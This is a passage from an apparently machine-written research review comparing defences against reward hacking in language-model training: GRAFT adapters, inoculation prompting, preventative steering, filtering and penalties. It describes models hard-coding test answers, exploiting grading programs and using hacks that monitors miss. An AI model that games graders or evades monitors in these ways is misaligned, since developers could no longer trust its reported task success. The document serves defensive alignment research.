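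GRAFT's advantage also depended on how often the model could hack. When Ward and colleagues closed the loophole on half of the prompts, all the methods reached about the same task score, because the model could keep learning the task on those prompts even if it hacked the rest. Inoculation prompting, one of the other methods, also matched GRAFT on hacking in this setting.

### Inoculation prompting

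Inoculation prompting needs no monitor during training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) train the model with prompts that explicitly request the unwanted behavior, then omit the request when the model is in use. Because the training prompt already accounts for the behavior, the model should be less likely to learn it as a general habit.

Unlike filtering, this can work when every sample carries the behavior. Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned a model on coding solutions that all cheated by hard-coding the answer to the visible test. With two of the four instructions they tested, the model solved more problems after training than before. Instructions that brought out the behavior more strongly in the original model also tended to prevent it better, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four settings. But the method can be sensitive to wording. In a test of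 sycophancy, changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" made an instruction much less effective.

The evidence from reinforcement learning is mixed. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that inoculation prompting reduced the broader misalignment that results from reward hacking by 75–90% in production training at Anthropic. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) notes that Anthropic has reported using the method on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, but also that the method only partly protects against hacking itself. In a coding experiment in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), models trained with inoculation prompting hacked at average rates of 23% to 45%, depending on the system prompt. A model trained without any intervention hacked 49.8% of the time under the system prompt used in its training. The rates varied so much between runs that some of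 the differences may be noise.

The results may be weaker partly because the instruction also changes what the model tries. In fine-tuning, the answers are fixed, but in reinforcement learning a request for hacks can lead the model to explore more of them. The behavior can also return after training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on insecure code with an inoculation prompt, still gave misaligned answers under other system prompts, including harmless ones. Deleting an adapter might be more thorough, since it removes parameters instead of only changing the prompt.

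In Ward and colleagues' main Countdown-Code test, inoculation prompting reduced hacking without eliminating it, and its task score was lower than GRAFT's. The comparison may understate what inoculation prompting can do, because they tuned the learning rate for GRAFT, penalties and preventative steering, but not for inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting used the same rate as the runs without intervention, three times GRAFT's. Xin and colleagues found that such differences in tuning explained many of the early gains from gradient surgery.

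### Preventative steering

Preventative steering applies the same idea to the model's activations. During training, the developer adds a vector that pushes the model toward the unwanted trait, and removes the vector afterward. In Countdown-Code, preventative steering also reduced hacking without eliminating it, and its task score was lower than GRAFT's.

In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) investigated how inoculation prompting and steering affect training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on answers written in an "evil" persona and measured how far the gradient would move the model's activations along the direction that represents that persona. Without a defense, the cosine similarity was 0.012, so training strengthened the persona. Inoculation prompting reduced it to nearly zero (0.002), and steering made it negative (−0.021).

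They then edited this component of the gradient directly, without using either defense. The results bear on gradient projection in general:

| Component of the gradient along the persona direction | "Evil" score after training (0 to 100) |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 90.0 |
| Removed | 89.6 |
| Forced to weaken the persona | 0.5 |
| Forced to strengthen the persona | 96.1 |

Removing the component, a form of projection, had almost no effect, evidently because the model learned the persona through other directions. This agrees with the failed test on reckless financial advice, in which projecting persona directions out of the weight gradients left misalignment at about 27%. Reversing the component prevented the persona, but doing so for more than one epoch made the model incoherent. When Grant and colleagues removed the component during inoculation prompting, the defense worked as well as before,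 so inoculation prompting must rely mainly on something else.

### Filtering and GRAFT in six toy environments

Ward and colleagues compare GRAFT with filtering in reinforcement learning on a much smaller model, SmolLM2-135M, using six simple tasks such as adding numbers, sorting lists and naming the colors of objects. Each task's environment gives extra reward for an unwanted habit. For example, a correct answer in the color task earns 1.0 and each of four filler words adds 0.1, but the monitor detects only three of the four. The habit earns no extra reward on half of the prompts in each environment.

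Filtering and penalties nearly eliminated the detectable forms of hacking, but the models still hacked at high rates in forms the monitor missed. Filtering failed even though the monitor caught every hack in the detectable forms, because training still reinforced the missed hacks at full strength, as in the LeetCode screening experiments.

GRAFT brought both detectable and undetectable hacking close to zero in the final models. Before Ward and colleagues deleted the forget adapter, the models used both kinds of hacks, without shifting toward undetectable ones. This is impressive given that most of the original model's few hacks were undetectable in four of the six environments.

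The GRAFT models often scored lower on the task than the models trained with penalties, though they did better than the original model. Ward and colleagues also modified pure GRAFT in the experiments. Separate anchor tasks were hard to find for such a weak model, so they used the same environment for the anchor rollouts and penalized the ones the monitor flagged. A fifth of all rollouts (128 out of 640) therefore trained the retain adapter with a penalty. Without any anchor rollouts, the task score fell almost to zero in two environments and below the original model's in a third.

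Another version used prompts without a loophole as anchors. The final models did not hack, even with 16 ordinary rollouts for each anchor. Penalties, by contrast, failed to eliminate hacking in five environments even when half of the rollouts were anchors. But the models may have learned the task from the anchor prompts, so it is unclear how much skill they gained from the ordinary rollouts.

GRAFT also tolerated a less sensitive monitor. Ward and colleagues had the monitor randomly miss 50%, 75% or 90% of the hacks it would otherwise have flagged. At every level, the GRAFT models hacked less than models trained with a penalty, though they often scored lower on the task. Random misses may be easier to handle than systematic ones, since Wong and colleagues found that monitors with random errors did as well as or better than real monitors of similar accuracy.

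### Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model

The largest experiment uses supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) contains 331 command-line tasks with exploitable grading, along with 3,632 hacks and 2,352 legitimate attempts by three leading models. Ward and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on attempts at 232 of these tasks and tested it on the other 99. Half of the training attempts were hacks, and a random fifth of those were labeled.

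With so few labels, discarding the labeled hacks reduces the share of hacks in the training data only from 50% to 44%. Ward and colleagues therefore also tested perfect filtering, which removes every hack. GRAFT had only the incomplete labels, and its anchor samples were a random 1% of the unlabeled data, which still contained hacks.

A real filter could probably catch more than a fifth of these hacks. Bercovich and colleagues tested a language model judge on the same collection, and its AUC was 0.97 with access to the model's reasoning and 0.92 without it. The experiment represents a case where labels are hard to get, for example because people have to check each attempt.

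Ward and colleagues tested the models with a prompt that told them to look for ways to pass without doing the task:

| Model | Hack rate when told to hack |
|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-32B | about 30% |
| Perfect filtering | about 30% |
| Both adapters trained on everything, one deleted | about 80% |
| GRAFT | 0% |

The GRAFT model attempted an honest solution to all 99 tasks, and it solved about as many as the model trained on perfectly filtered data. With only 99 attempts, one per task, its true rate of dishonest attempts could still be up to about 3%. Each method also had only one training run.

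GRAFT did better than perfect filtering, apparently because it also reduced the model's existing willingness to hack on request. Filtering only avoids teaching the model new hacks, so that willingness remained. One possible explanation is that the forget adapter pushed the model toward hacking during training, so the retain adapter had to counteract it to fit the honest attempts, and this counteracting effect remained after the forget adapter was deleted. Preventative steering can have a similar effect. In Grant and colleagues' experiments, it reduced the "evil" score of a model that already had the trait from 34.3 to 2.1, even though the model was still training on evil answers.

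Whether this is desirable depends on the situation. The GRAFT model did not follow an instruction to test a grading program for weaknesses, but someone may have a good reason to ask for that. Ward and colleagues acknowledge this and present the result only as evidence that GRAFT can reduce a tendency.

Without the special prompt, the results are little help in choosing the best method. Every method except ordinary fine-tuning and filtering with the incomplete labels had a hack rate below about 5%. This includes the version that trained both adapters on everything, which also solved more tasks than GRAFT. That version and GRAFT had nearly equal hack rates without the prompt but very different ones with it.

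### Why undetected hacks become rare

The retain adapter still trains on the hacks that the monitor misses, so the mask alone cannot explain why the final models rarely use them. Ward and colleagues propose three explanations.

The first is that the model has little incentive to explore undetectable hacks once it can earn the full reward with a detectable one. A penalty removes the reward for detectable hacks, so undetectable ones earn more by comparison. This explanation fits the Countdown-Code results, where undetectable hacks never became common. But in some of the toy environments, the models produced undetectable hacks throughout training, and in the 32-billion-parameter experiment the training data was fixed, so there was no exploration to prevent.

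GRAFT's changed baseline also limits this form of protection. Suppose a group contains 12 detected hacks, one undetected hack and three failures, and all the hacks earn the same reward. Ordinary GRPO would give the undetected hack an advantage of only 0.48, because most of the group did equally well. GRAFT leaves the detected hacks out of the mean, which raises that advantage to 1.92, so an undetected hack can still strongly influence the retain adapter.

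The second explanation is inoculation. If the forget adapter also makes undetected hacks more likely, the model already assigns them a high probability, so they produce smaller updates in the retain adapter. Riché and colleagues use this effect alone in their inoculation adapters. They train an adapter on the unwanted behavior, freeze it, train a second adapter on the mixed data, and then discard the first. Averaged over nine fine-tuning setups, inoculation adapters offered better trade-offs than the other methods tested, including inoculation prompting and preventative steering, though the uncertainty was large. GRAFT did better than an inoculation adapter in the 32-billion-parameter experiment, which suggests that inoculation by a fixed adapter does not fully explain GRAFT's results.

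The third is absorption, which Cloud and colleagues proposed for pretraining. In absorption, undetected hacks mainly strengthen features the forget adapter already has, instead of creating new ones in the retain adapter. The evidence for this is weak. If absorption were happening, gradient sizes should differ clearly between the two sets of parameters, but Ward and colleagues did not find this in exploratory tests on the toy environments.

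Inoculation and absorption both require the forget adapter to learn something more general than the detected hacks, which it sometimes does. Ward and colleagues tested the Countdown-Code models on LeetCode problems in a similar format. With both adapters active, the models hacked in 39.6% of attempts, up from 11.5% before reinforcement learning, and most of these hacks were of a kind impossible in Countdown-Code. Deleting the forget adapter reduced the rate to 9.9%. However, in four of five formats less like the training environment, the forget adapter barely affected the hack rate.

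The method can therefore fail if the detected hacks are a poor guide to the undetected ones. In the toy addition task, Ward and colleagues swapped the forms that the monitor could and could not detect. The final GRAFT model then hacked about 60% of the time.

### When the model only hacks

GRAFT can cause severe signal starvation because it leaves the reward for hacking in place. If the model with both adapters learns to hack on every attempt, its rollouts contain no correct solutions for training to reinforce.

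This happened in a modified version of the toy sorting task. In the original version, prompts where the hack earned nothing included a formatting instruction, so the model could learn to recognize them. Ward and colleagues replaced this instruction with a much subtler cue. The model hacked on every type of prompt, even where it gained nothing, and could not learn to sort with GRAFT. It did slightly better on the task when trained with a penalty, because the penalty made honest sorting worthwhile on more of the prompts.

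Honest solutions can lose influence before they disappear. The table shows how the advantage of the only correct answer in a group of 16 changes as the monitor catches more hacks and fewer honest failures remain. The penalty for a caught hack equals the full reward for a correct answer.

| Other attempts in the group | Screening | Penalty | GRAFT (retain adapter) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 failures, 1 caught hack | 3.74 | 3.87 | 2.82 |
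| 8 failures, 7 caught hacks | 2.83 | 3.87 | 1.78 |
| 15 caught hacks | 0 | 3.87 | 0 |

For the retain adapter, GRAFT compares correct answers only with other unflagged attempts. If every other attempt in the group is a flagged hack, the correct answer has nothing to be compared with, and its advantage is zero. Several correct answers would also have zero advantage, because they all earn the same reward. A penalty avoids this problem by treating each flagged hack as a failure, which gives correct answers a positive advantage.

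Such groups are most likely on hard problems. Screening also gives the retain adapter no signal in the last row, but unlike GRAFT, it doesn't train the model to produce more of the caught hacks. GRAFT could therefore make starvation on hard problems worse over time. Ward and colleagues don't report results by difficulty, so the size of this effect is unknown. In Countdown-Code, the model hacked in at most 38% of attempts, which left plenty of honest attempts to learn from.

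Anchor rollouts can help because the forget adapter is inactive when the model generates them. But they require tasks that teach the same skill without the loophole, or at least a penalty that works reasonably well. Ward and colleagues suggest using easier tasks that a developer can verify are free of hacks. The model would still have to apply what it learned to harder tasks.

### Skill lost with the forget adapter

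Deleting the forget adapter can also remove useful skills, because unflagged rollouts train both adapters. In the four coding formats where the forget adapter barely affected hacking, deleting it lowered task performance by 3 to 7 percentage points. Anchor rollouts reduce this risk by training the retain adapter to work without the forget adapter.

False alarms cause a similar problem, because an honest solution that the monitor flags trains only the forget adapter. Ward and colleagues tested monitors that missed more hacks but don't report tests with more false alarms. Their reinforcement learning experiments also used simple rules as monitors, while a company would more likely use a language model judge.

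GRAFT adds little computation, since each update takes about as much as in ordinary training with adapters of the same total size, and training usually needs about as many steps. In some of the toy environments, however, the final model's hack rate fell only after the reward had stopped improving, so a developer who stopped training when the reward levelled off would have deployed a model that still hacked.

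Developers can combine GRAFT with penalties. With several monitors, they could penalize the hacks that one monitor catches and use the others only for masking. With a single monitor, they could penalize flagged anchor rollouts, as in the toy environments, and adjust the share of anchors. A larger share would give the retain adapter more training in honest behavior, but it would also expose it to more of the penalty, which would increase the pressure on it to learn hacks that the monitor misses.
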